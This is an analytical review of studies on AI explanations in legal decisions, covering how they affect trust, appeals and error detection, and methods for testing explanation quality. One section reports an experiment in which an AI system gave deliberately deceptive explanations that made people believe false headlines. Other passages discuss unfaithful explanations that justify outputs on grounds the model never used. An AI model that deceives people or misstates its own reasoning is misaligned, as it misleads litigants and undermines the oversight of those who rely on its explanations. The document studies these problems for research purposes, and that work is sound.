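The evidence from criminal justice is less alarming. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), 48 people made parole decisions with AI advice, both with and without explanations about fairness. They agreed with the AI 58.9 percent of the time without the explanations and 56.6 percent with them. The 95 percent confidence interval for the change, calculated from the reported test, runs from a fall of about 6.6 percentage points to a rise of about 2.1, so this kind of explanation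 is unlikely to increase acceptance by much. But the agreement rates combine correct and incorrect advice, so we can't tell from them whether people followed less of the bad advice.

Judges who call a system trustworthy in an experiment may also pay less attention to it in real cases than that answer suggests. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on risk assessment tools in criminal courts, concludes that the tools have so far changed judges' pretrial and sentencing decisions only modestly, if at all.

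### People who trusted the system more did worse

The clearest evidence linking trust to mistakes comes from outside law. In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024) gave 136 people short texts, each with a question and an answer, and asked whether the answer was correct. Each person saw four right answers and four wrong ones. Some people also saw highlights, others saw written explanations, and two control groups saw neither. The explanation always supported the answer, even when it was wrong.

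Among the people who saw explanations, those who trusted the system more tended to judge fewer answers correctly. The correlation was −0.38, where −1 is a perfect inverse relation and 0 is no relation. Performance also correlated negatively with how satisfied people were with the explanations (−0.25) and how helpful they found them (−0.26).

These correlations don't show that trust caused the mistakes. People rated their trust after finishing all eight questions, so someone who had noticed several wrong answers would naturally give a lower rating. The correlations also depend on the mix of right and wrong answers. Participants accepted 515 of the 544 right answers (95 percent) and 261 of the 544 wrong ones (48 percent). Since they accepted nearly all the right answers, their scores differed mainly in how many wrong answers they accepted, and more trust could hardly raise a score. Someone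 who accepted all eight answers would score four, but would have scored seven if only one answer had been wrong. With that mix, trust might have correlated with higher scores.

The correlations also compare people rather than explanations. Performance did not differ significantly between the types of explanation, or between people who had explanations and people who had none. People trusted the system significantly more when the explanation was a sentence copied or paraphrased from the text than when ChatGPT had written it, but each group judged 81 of 120 answers correctly. This suggests that stated trust can be a poor guide to how well people judge answers.

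If a legal publisher chose between these two explanations by asking users which system they trusted, it would pick the copied sentence, and its users would make as many mistakes as before.

### Counting right and wrong answers separately

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, chose high school graduates who couldn't easily check the answers they were shown. This makes the experiment relevant to lay users of legal AI, although the questions came from an Indian engineering entrance exam in mathematics, physics and chemistry. There were five groups of 25 people. Each person judged four right and four wrong answers and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment.

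One group saw only the answer. A second also saw the model's full reasoning, and a third saw a summary of the reasoning instead. The last two groups saw explanations written after the answer, one arguing for it and the other arguing both for and against it.

The paper reports how often people accepted right answers and how often their judgments were correct overall. Because half the answers were wrong, these figures also give the rate at which people accepted wrong answers:

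acceptance when wrong = 1 + acceptance when right − 2 × accuracy

For the group that saw only the answer, this is 1 + 0.609 − 2 × 0.538 = 0.533.

| Participants saw the answer and | Acceptance when right | Acceptance when wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing else | 60.9% | 53.3% | 7.6 points |
| the model's full reasoning | 76.0% | 55.2% | 20.8 points |
| a summary of the reasoning | 64.6% | 52.2% | 12.4 points |
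| an argument for the answer | 75.0% | 58.4% | 16.6 points |
| arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

An argument for the answer raised acceptance of right answers by 14 points and of wrong answers by 5. According to the abstract, such explanations are persuasive but not informative, and only arguments for and against helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The table supports a milder conclusion, because the difference in acceptance between right and wrong answers was larger with every kind of explanation than with the answer alone, and it was as large with the full reasoning as with arguments on both sides.

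The groups are too small to settle the matter. Each acceptance rate comes from about 100 judgments, so a change of 5 points could easily be due to chance. The 14-point rise for right answers is a little more convincing, but the judgments came from only 25 people per group, and each person's answers are probably correlated.

Palod and colleagues also measure what they call false trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong. It was highest, at 47.3 percent, in the group with no explanation. The group that saw an argument for the answer scored 43.9 percent, even though it accepted more wrong answers, because it also accepted many more right ones. False trust is the measure a court needs if it wants to know how many of its signed orders are wrong. For Orre, who faces a wrong recommendation, the important number is how often panelists accept wrong recommendations.

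### Explanations written to deceive

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested deliberately deceptive explanations in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*. Their 1,192 participants rated 20 news headlines or trivia statements from "definitely false" to "definitely true", saw an AI system's verdict, and could then revise their rating. Half of the verdicts were deceptive. Some participants saw only the verdict, while others also saw a reason written by GPT-3, a language model from 2020.

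When people judged news headlines, deceptive explanations increased belief in false headlines and lowered belief in true ones, compared with a deceptive verdict alone. Deceptive explanations were also more persuasive than honest ones. Doing well on a test of careful thinking did not necessarily protect people. This is fairly direct evidence for the sceptics, since the researchers knew which verdicts were wrong and the explanations made people believe those verdicts more. But the researchers had selected the explanations from several candidates to show deception at its most effective, so explanations for ordinary mistakes may have a smaller effect.

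At least one trivia item also looks mislabeled. An example in the paper labels as true the statement that an aircraft's black box is black, and labels as deceptive the explanation that it is bright orange. Flight recorders are orange, so if the experiment used the item as printed, people who believed the "deceptive" explanation were right. This doesn't affect the result for headlines.

Readers did find deceptive explanations less credible when the reason given, even if true, would not support the verdict. In the Tavelin dispute, a panelist might notice that the age of Orre's website doesn't prove bad faith. But the rationale for a transfer has no such gap in its logic, even though it leaves out his price list.

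### Legal advice from a model and from a lawyer

Stated trust in legal AI also depends on whether people know they are dealing with AI. In *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024), lay people were more willing to act on advice from a language model than on advice from lawyers when they didn't know who had written it. This may be because they took complex language as a sign of quality. The comparison may have been unfair to the lawyers, who don't normally answer a legal problem in one paragraph.

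People are more cautious in surveys that name AI as the source. *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026) reports that people generally trust language models less than they trust experts, online search, and friends and family, but more than newspapers and television. Older adults expressed somewhat more trust in the models' information on legal matters. In *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026), one respondent said they would never rely on AI in a legal dispute, while another would use it to find overlooked points but warned against following it blindly.

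These answers are consistent if people doubt AI in general but find a particular piece of AI writing convincing. A tenant who distrusts chatbots could still act on a confident paragraph about an eviction notice. But willingness to act is a form of stated trust, so none of these answers show whether the advice was worth following.

### Losing a case with and without an explanation

*People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release from UCD Smurfit School, describes a study with Trinity College Dublin in which 859 UK adults imagined that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group read how the AI worked (a process explanation), another read how it had reached its recommendation (an outcome explanation), and a third got no explanation. All ratings were on a seven-point scale.

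| Measure | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable (cognitive trust) | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional confidence in the process (affective trust) | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (process), 4.33 (outcome) |

An explanation raised cognitive trust from clearly below the scale's midpoint of 4 to slightly above it. Intention to appeal fell but stayed above the midpoint, so the average participant still leaned toward appealing.

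The press release does not mention varying whether the ruling was right, so the study can't show misplaced trust. An explanation that discouraged an appeal would have saved the loser time and money if the ruling was correct, but helped a mistake go uncorrected if it was wrong. Participants were also only imagining the case, so they lost nothing by accepting the ruling and would not have had to pay a lawyer to appeal.

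Courts should still worry that a general account of how the AI works lowered the intention to appeal by 0.80 points, nearly as much as the 0.93 points for an account of the recommendation itself. A general account doesn't reveal whether the AI made a mistake in a person's case. However, general information may sometimes be a good reason to accept a ruling, for example if the system is accurate and a judge checks its work. Kolarova and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, argue that people deciding whether to contest a decision need to know what a system is for and how it is used, as well as how it weighs its inputs. That supports giving process explanations, but the ratings can't show that participants used them in this way.

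Everyone in the Dublin study lost, which gives it one advantage over studies that mix winners and losers. In an experiment outside law with 929 people, Pfeuffer found that a favourable outcome was the strongest single predictor of whether people considered an AI system's decisions fair and trusted it. A winner's rating may therefore reflect little more than the outcome.

### Respect and uncorrected errors

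The Dublin researchers attribute the rise in trust mainly to perceived respect, which accounted for 61 to 72 percent of the relationship between explanations and trust. In their view, an explanation shows that the court takes people's need to understand the decision seriously. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found a similar benefit in two experiments reported in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*. People considered AI judges less fair than human ones, but the difference shrank when the AI judge held a hearing or gave more interpretable decisions. People obey the law partly because they think its procedures are just, so perceived fairness also matters after the case ends.

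Supporters can defend explanations even if they don't help people catch errors. Most people who lose a case may have lost it correctly, but they still have to live with the result. An explanation may help them accept it without feeling that a machine has dismissed them. Lower trust and more appeals would not make these people better off.

According to Metikoš and van Domselaar, letting litigants contest a decision can correct errors and can also respect their dignity, either as rational and autonomous individuals or as members of a community. An explanation meant to respect people as rational individuals seems to need to be faithful, at least when the court presents it as the grounds for the decision. Someone who decides not to appeal because of grounds that played no part in the decision has not had the chance to judge it for themselves. A courteous but inaccurate explanation might still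 make them feel included, but only as long as they didn't discover that it was inaccurate.

To illustrate the worry about appeals with invented numbers, suppose that 1,000 people lose their cases and 100 of those rulings are wrong. If the court gives no explanation, 40 percent of them appeal. A reassuring explanation lowers this to 30 percent, whether or not the ruling was wrong, while a specific explanation lets people see whether the court missed something.

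| Explanation | Appeals against the 900 right rulings | Appeals against the 100 wrong rulings | Total appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 360 | 40 | 400 |
| Reassuring | 270 | 30 | 300 |
| Specific | 225 | 60 | 285 |

Both explanations reduce the total number of appeals, and the specific one reduces it more. But the reassuring explanation leaves ten more wrong rulings unchallenged, while the specific one leads to appeals against 20 more. A court that counted only appeals would consider both explanations successful. The Dublin result is consistent with either pattern.

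An unchallenged mistake can also affect other cases. If a model keeps missing evidence of earlier trade, a single appeal by someone like Orre could expose the problem for other respondents. But the organisation that runs the disputes might prefer whichever explanation produces the fewest appeals, since appeals cost it money. It would then choose the explanations that most discourage people from appealing, including people with good grounds.

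An explanation can both show respect and help correct errors. If Orre learns from a letter that the system found no evidence that he sold lamps before 2012, he can check that against his own records, and he may also feel that someone has considered his case. Showing respect is a good reason to send such a letter, but it doesn't justify treating a fall in appeals as proof that the letter works.

Researchers could separate the two effects by repeating the Dublin experiment and adding a fact to each participant's imagined history, so that half of the rulings are wrong. One group would receive a polite letter of acknowledgment that gives no reasons, and another would receive the specific findings. If the polite letter reduced appeals against right and wrong rulings equally, while the findings reduced only appeals against right ones, courts would have a reason to prefer the findings even if both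 groups felt equally respected.

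## How to test the quality of a legal explanation

Five methods test an explanation better than trust ratings or appeal numbers do, but they measure different things, so an explanation can do well on one and fail another.

### Overlap with an expert's reasons

The cheapest test compares an explanation with one that a lawyer or a court produced. For highlights, precision is the share of the model's passages that the expert also marked, and recall is the share of the expert's passages that the model found. F1 combines them:

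F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose an expert marks three paragraphs in the Tavelin file, on the trademark, the paid links and Orre's price list. One explanation highlights the trademark, the paid links and two paragraphs about procedure. Its precision is 2/4 and its recall is 2/3, so its F1 is 0.57. Another highlights only the price list, so its precision is 1, its recall is 1/3 and its F1 is 0.50. The first explanation scores higher, although it leaves out the price list, the only document that could change the result.

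A low score can also make a small fault look serious. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, GPT-5.4 assessed recent freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. When the researchers compared the paragraphs it cited with those the court cited, the F1 score was only 0.51 to 0.53. But the model had found 81 to 86 percent of the court's cited paragraphs that were available to it. It lost points largely by citing too many paragraphs, about 21 per case against the court's 13, which is a much smaller fault than missing evidence.

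The usual scores for written explanations, such as ROUGE and BLEU, count words and phrases shared with a reference text, so they penalize a good explanation that uses different ones. Counting shared reasons instead could avoid this, but people have to agree on what counts as one reason. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, had two research assistants count the separate arguments in 50 legal submissions. The assistants gave the same number for only one submission, mostly because one of them divided the texts more finely.

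In law, overlap tests have mainly shown that highlights from prediction models overlap little with the passages courts cite, as Staliūnaitė and colleagues found. But a faithful highlight can also score zero, for instance if it marks the sentence about Orre's silence.

### Ratings by lawyers

Lawyers can recognize a good reason even when the wording is unfamiliar. For *Vichara*, three advocates with seven or eight years' experience rated 25 explanations from each of four language models on a scale of 1 to 5. The table compares their average ratings with two automatic scores on the larger of the paper's datasets.

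| Model | Clarity | Linking | Usefulness | ROUGE-1 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 4.57 | 4.96 | 4.37 | 38.60 | 3.24 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.11 | 4.44 | 3.85 | 35.75 | 2.74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.44 | 3.29 | 3.33 | 38.70 | 7.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.43 | 3.77 | 3.29 | 32.14 | 3.06 |

The advocates clearly preferred GPT-4o mini, but Qwen did best on most of the automatic scores, even though it had the lowest rating for linking. A developer who relied on word overlap would have chosen explanations that the advocates found much worse.

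But linking measures how well an explanation supports the predicted outcome, whether or not the prediction is right. GPT-4o mini predicted about 80 percent of cases correctly, so if the 25 explanations were a fair sample, about five of them supported a wrong prediction. An average of 4.96 over 75 ratings means that the advocates deducted only three points in total, so they would have given those five nearly full marks. That was reasonable given the question they were asked, but it means that a model could score well with a skilful argument for either side.

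The ratings have other problems. The paper reports a standard deviation of 0.21 across the three advocates' average scores for GPT-4o mini's linking. This can't be right, because three averages with a mean of 4.96 on a scale that stops at 5 can have a standard deviation of at most about 0.08. The system's input also includes text that its software labels as the present court's ruling, so the advocates may partly have been rating how well a model retold a judge's reasons.

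*Rethinking Legal Judgement Prediction in a Realistic Scenario* (Nigam, Deroy and colleagues, 2024) introduced the clarity and linking ratings and reports results more favourable to these ratings. The researchers tested six versions of the input and prompt with GPT-3.5 Turbo on Indian Supreme Court cases. The version that gave the model only the facts had the lowest clarity rating (3.13) and the lowest F1 for predictions (0.70). The version with statutes, precedents, lower-court rulings, arguments and an instruction to think step by step had the highest clarity rating (3.73) and the highest F1 (0.74). Ratings may therefore help a developer choose between versions of a system, but they could still be useless for telling right predictions from wrong ones within one version.

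*Archimedes-AUEB at SemEval-2024 Task 5* (Chlapanis, Androutsopoulos and Galanis, 2024), a small study of questions on American civil procedure, comes closer to testing that. The study used a small model trained to answer the questions and explain its answers, and a law professor and a law student assessed the explanations. Of the explanations for 16 correct answers, only eight agreed with the textbook author's analysis. Of those for 16 wrong answers, 12 were clear, and these helped the assessors diagnose the mistakes: eight came from missing legal knowledge and four from poor reasoning. Such explanations are useful to an auditor who already knows that an answer is wrong, but the panelist in the Tavelin dispute has to find out whether the answer is wrong.

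### Ratings by a language model

Lawyers' time is expensive, so developers often ask a language model to grade explanations instead. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* compared lawyers' ratings with a language model's. GPT-5.4 wrote its assessments under three prompts. One gave no guidance on how to reason, one gave a legal expert's description of the steps in the court's test, and one had the model work out the steps from the court's official guide. Under this test, the court considers whether the state interfered with someone's expression and whether the interference was lawful, had a legitimate aim, and was necessary in a democratic society.

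Three senior law students then compared each step with the court's own reasoning and scored its comprehensiveness out of 5. Three language models, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, did the same.

| Prompt | Students' average | Model judges' average | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 3.95 | 3.61 | 82% |
| Expert's steps | 4.45 | 4.13 | 77% |
| Court's guide | 4.22 | 4.00 | 77% |

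Always predicting a violation would also have been right 77 percent of the time, and the 82 percent is only one more correct case out of 22. So the prompt that produced the best reasoning did not produce better predictions. Across 60 scored assessments, the correlation between comprehensiveness and a correct prediction was 0.08. Assessments with correct predictions averaged 4.27, and those with wrong predictions 4.20. The students gave both groups nearly the same scores even though they had the court's reasoning in front of them.

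With only 60 assessments, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.18 to 0.33, so a modest relationship may still exist. But a court could not use these scores to decide which predictions to trust.

Close reading revealed faults that don't show in the averages. In *Tergek v Türkiye*, which concerned printouts sent to a prisoner, the court accepted that prison staff couldn't reasonably check large numbers of photocopies for hidden messages. The model addressed the question of necessity but missed this practical point, and that step scored only 2.

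The students' scores for comprehensiveness also had a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.09, a standard measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. 87 percent of their scores were within one point of each other, but most scores were 4 or 5, so chance alone would produce a lot of agreement. The advocates in *Vichara* agreed much more, with values between 0.63 and 0.70 on a similar measure. One reason may be that they rated four models of very different quality, so the differences were more obvious.

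The three model judges agreed with each other (alpha of 0.41) more than the students did. But the judges' scores correlated only weakly with the students' average, at 0.16 to 0.33. The researchers conclude that model judges are consistent but can't replace people.

That conclusion may be too hard on the models, because the students' scores contain so much noise. If one student's scores have a reliability of about 0.09, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of three:

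3 × 0.09 / (1 + 2 × 0.09) = 0.23

Even a judge that perfectly measured what the students were trying to measure would be expected to correlate with their average at only √0.23, or about 0.48. GPT-5.5 reached 0.33, roughly two thirds of that. This is only a rough guide, but it suggests that we can't tell from the study whether the models were measuring the wrong thing or the students were too inconsistent for anyone to match.

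A model judge may also reward skilful presentation. Suttle and Lillis took 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland on which the judges had split. They had four models write arguments for each side, and 20 models or model settings decide the cases. They assigned the advocate models to sides at random, so each should have won about half the time if the quality of advocacy made no difference. They report that stronger advocates won 58 to 71 percent of cases on average, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63 percent and over 90 percent of cases.

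Some of this is proper, since a judge should prefer a better legal argument. In a separate test, the same advocate argued against itself, but only one version used a summary of the arguments from the real case. That version won more often in all eight match-ups, usually by a small margin, so legal content seems to have mattered somewhat. Form may have mattered too. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments, and neither rated GPT-4o's as the weakest, although the model judges consistently did. The graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of the 180 pairs.

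The order of the arguments also affected the result, which is harder to justify. Reversing it changed the winner in 11 to 58 percent of trials, depending on the judge. The 58 percent rate came from a small GPT-5 model with minimal reasoning. That model was also the least affected by the advocates' quality, probably because it couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones, so being hard to persuade would have been a poor reason for a developer to choose it.

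Suttle and Lillis tested only decisions about cases, but a model that compares two explanations could have the same weaknesses. Developers can show the model each pair in both orders and discard any preference that changes with the order. They should also compare a sample of the model's preferences with the judgments of several lawyers.

### Predicting the answer in a changed case

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* measured how much explanations help a predictor guess a model's answers to similar questions. Researchers can run a similar test with people by asking them to read an explanation and predict the model's answers to changed versions of the case, even if they think those answers would be legally wrong.

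In the Tavelin dispute, the plausible explanation for "transfer" cites the trademark, the paid links and the lack of proof of earlier trade, while the faithful explanation cites Orre's silence. The table applies both explanations to four versions of the file. The results for the last two versions are invented.

| Change to the file | Prediction from the plausible explanation | Prediction from the faithful explanation | Model's answer |
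|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the passage on paid links | Deny | Transfer | Transfer |
| Delete the sentence saying that Orre didn't respond | Transfer | Deny | Deny |
| Replace the price list with a certified invoice from 2009 | Deny | Transfer | Transfer |
| Change the domain name to "tavelinshop" | Transfer | Transfer | Transfer |

The plausible explanation leads to one correct prediction out of four, and the faithful one leads to four. Someone who saw no explanation and always guessed "transfer" would get three right. The plausible explanation makes the reader worse at predicting the model than having no explanation. Researchers need a group without explanations to discover this. They should also choose changes that reverse the model's answer about half the time, so that repeating the original answer isn't a good strategy.

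An explanation can get full marks on this test even if no panelist could use it as a reason for an order, so the test suits an auditor better than a panelist. As in the consistency test, the auditor has to vary features that shouldn't matter, such as the respondent's country.

No published experiment appears to have run this test with lawyers. The closest legal evidence comes from automated tests, such as the one by Sadhu and colleagues.

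### Catching planted errors

The panelist mainly needs an explanation that helps them reject a wrong recommendation. Researchers can measure this directly by giving people a mix of correct outputs and outputs with known errors. They again have to count rejections of correct and wrong outputs separately, because someone who rejects everything catches every error.

This test doesn't require anyone to decide whether an explanation is well written or faithful, but it can't reveal unequal treatment like that in the payslip example. The planted errors may also be easier or harder to notice than the mistakes real systems make, and people who know they are in an experiment may check more carefully than they would at work.

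The closest legal result is from Sekwenz and colleagues, but their experiment had no group that saw the recommendation alone.

### When experts don't agree on the answer

The prediction test has clear correct answers, because researchers can run the model and record what it does. The other tests depend on someone knowing the right answer or recognizing a good reason, which is often difficult in law.

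In *Human Performance on the AI Legal Case Verdict Classification Task*, Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2023) asked 41 final-year students to decide whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation of the right to a fair trial. The students read the facts as the court had summarized them and gave a verdict, then read the relevant law and gave a second verdict. They were right 51 percent of the time. About 60 percent of the cases were violations, so always answering "violation" would have been right more often.

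Legal training made no significant difference to accuracy. Computer science students were right 49 percent of the time, law students who hadn't studied human rights 53 percent, and those who had studied human rights or worked on human rights cases 48 percent. Giving students a structured model of the law on fair trials made them faster but not significantly more accurate.

Mumford and colleagues conclude that the facts alone are not enough to classify a verdict accurately, and suggest adding references to leading precedents. Their results support this for students, but not necessarily for experienced lawyers, because no practising experts took part. The students averaged only about 11 minutes per case. Nigam and colleagues cite earlier work in which legal experts had an agreement rate of 94 percent on Indian Supreme Court judgments. That work used the whole case text, including the proceedings.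 The two results come from different courts and different kinds of readers, so comparing them doesn't show how much the extra text helps.

Researchers shouldn't assume that a verdict was obvious from the facts just because a court reached it. Lawyers who reject a correct prediction in a case that could have gone either way weren't necessarily careless. Researchers can avoid much of this problem by planting errors that can be confirmed from a document or a clear rule, such as a missed deadline or reliance on a repealed provision. For errors of judgment, several experts should independently decide each case from the full file. Researchers could then use the cases on which the experts agree for the main test and report the rest separately.

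### An adequate experiment

An experiment to test the three views of explanation would need at least three groups of practising lawyers. These groups would see the same files and recommendations, some right and some wrong. One group would see only the recommendations, another would also see faithful explanations, and a third would see unfaithful explanations instead. Adding a fourth group that works without AI would show whether the system helps at all.

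Researchers can label explanations faithful or unfaithful only if they know how the program reached its recommendations. They could use a program with simple rules, as Lakkaraju and Bastani did for bail. In the Tavelin dispute, the program might recommend "transfer" because it has wrongly recorded that Orre had no earlier trade. The faithful explanation would list that finding, and the unfaithful one would justify the transfer on grounds the program never used.

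The two explanations should have the same length, tone and number of citations. Before the test, other lawyers should rate how convincing they are, and the researchers should revise them until the ratings are about equal. Otherwise, one explanation might perform better because it is better written rather than more faithful. In some files, the unfaithful explanation should also discuss earlier trade. This would show whether faithfulness itself matters, or whether any mention of the disputed fact is enough to make lawyers check the price list.

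Each lawyer might judge 16 short files, four of them with wrong recommendations. If half the recommendations were wrong, the lawyers would soon become more suspicious than they would be at work. The lawyers should give a decision and a reason for each file, and the researchers should count an error as caught only if the lawyer identifies it. The researchers should also record the time taken and announce the main comparisons in advance.

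The number of lawyers depends on how large an improvement the experiment has to detect. Suppose a better explanation would raise the share of caught errors to 60 percent, from the 46 percent that Sekwenz and colleagues found with a rationale. For an 80 percent chance of detecting this with a two-sided test at the 5 percent level, each group needs:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.46 × 0.54 + 0.60 × 0.40] / (0.60 − 0.46)²

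The first factor is 7.84, the bracket is 0.4884 and the denominator is 0.0196, so n is about 196, or roughly 200 people per group. Three groups would need about 600 lawyers, far more than most experiments on explanations have had. Comparing all three pairs of groups, with a simple correction for making three comparisons, would require about 260 per group.

This calculation assumes that each lawyer judges only one wrong recommendation. Giving each lawyer four would require fewer lawyers but more judgments, because some lawyers are more careful than others, so one lawyer's answers are not independent. If the correlation between a lawyer's answers is 0.2 (an invented figure), the researchers need 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6 times as many judgments, which is about 314 per group, or 79 lawyers with four each. The experiment would still need many different files, since an explanation that helps with four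 particular errors may not help with others.

The researchers also have to check that lawyers don't start rejecting correct recommendations. If lawyers accept 87 percent of these in both groups, ruling out a drop of five percentage points would take about 560 independent judgments per group, at the same 80 percent power and with a one-sided 5 percent test. The need for so many judgments is one reason to include more correct files than wrong ones.

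If lawyers caught more errors with the faithful explanations than with the other kind or with the recommendation alone, and didn't reject more correct recommendations, that would support the view that explanations let people check outputs. If they caught fewer errors with both kinds of explanation than with the recommendation alone, the sceptics would be right about this task. If both kinds helped equally, a checkable reason would be useful even when it isn't the model's own, which would fit the justification view.

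### AR-Bench as a source of errors

Writing enough realistic mistakes would be a lot of work, but Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AR-BENCH*, have already built a dataset of 8,700 Chinese criminal judgments, some with planted errors. Three graduate students built the errors after a prosecutor had explained the common types. The wrong versions contain one of six errors:

- a similar but incorrect charge;
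- a missing charge;
- a prison term outside the legal limits;
- a prison term that ignores an aggravating or mitigating factor;
- a fine outside a fixed range;
- a fine outside a range that depends on the amount of money involved.

In one example, the altered judgment changes a man's conviction from contract fraud to ordinary fraud and raises his fine from 5,000 to 80,000 yuan. In another, a drunk taxi driver hits someone during a blood test after an accident. The original judgment convicts him of dangerous driving and obstructing officials, but the altered one mentions only dangerous driving.

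These errors have a known source, and the original judgment provides a correct version for comparison. But some errors are clearer than others. To create a prison sentence that ignores a mitigating factor, the team raised the term to between 90 and 100 percent of the maximum, which a lawyer might consider harsh but still within the judge's discretion. The team created other errors by copying the reasoning of a similar case into the judgment, so a reader might notice that the reasoning doesn't fit the facts without understanding the legal mistake.

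The errors may also be too easy to detect. Li and colleagues report that people scored 49.5 for detecting errors in a sample of 150 judgments, and the model Qwen3-Max scored 48.46. The score is a macro-F1, the average of one F1 for judgments with errors and another for judgments without. A score near 50 could come from guessing, or from a sample in which every judgment contained an error and people caught nearly all of them. In the second case, people's F1 would be 99 for judgments with errors and zero for judgments without. They would have caught about 98 percent of the errors, and Qwen3-Max about 94 percent.

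That reading is probably right, because the researchers used the same sample to test whether people could classify and correct the errors. If so, an explanation could hardly raise the detection rate, and the sample can't be used to measure false alarms. Researchers would have to pilot the cases with practising Chinese criminal lawyers and choose errors that the lawyers catch about half the time without an explanation.

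Another result suggests that errors are harder to detect when the explanation supports the wrong outcome than when it conflicts with it. When Qwen3-Max was given only the facts and the outcome, its detection score was 87.1. Adding the original, correct reasoning raised the score to 95.1, perhaps because the reasoning conflicted with the altered outcome. Adding the altered reasoning instead, which supported the wrong outcome, raised it only to 91.5. Lawyers may respond differently than the model.

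Researchers can't get faithful explanations from AR-Bench, because people planted the errors and there is no model reasoning to explain. They could instead write a simple sentencing program that makes the same mistakes, for example by ignoring whether the defendant confessed. A faithful explanation would list the factors the program used, and a lawyer would have to notice that the confession wasn't among them.
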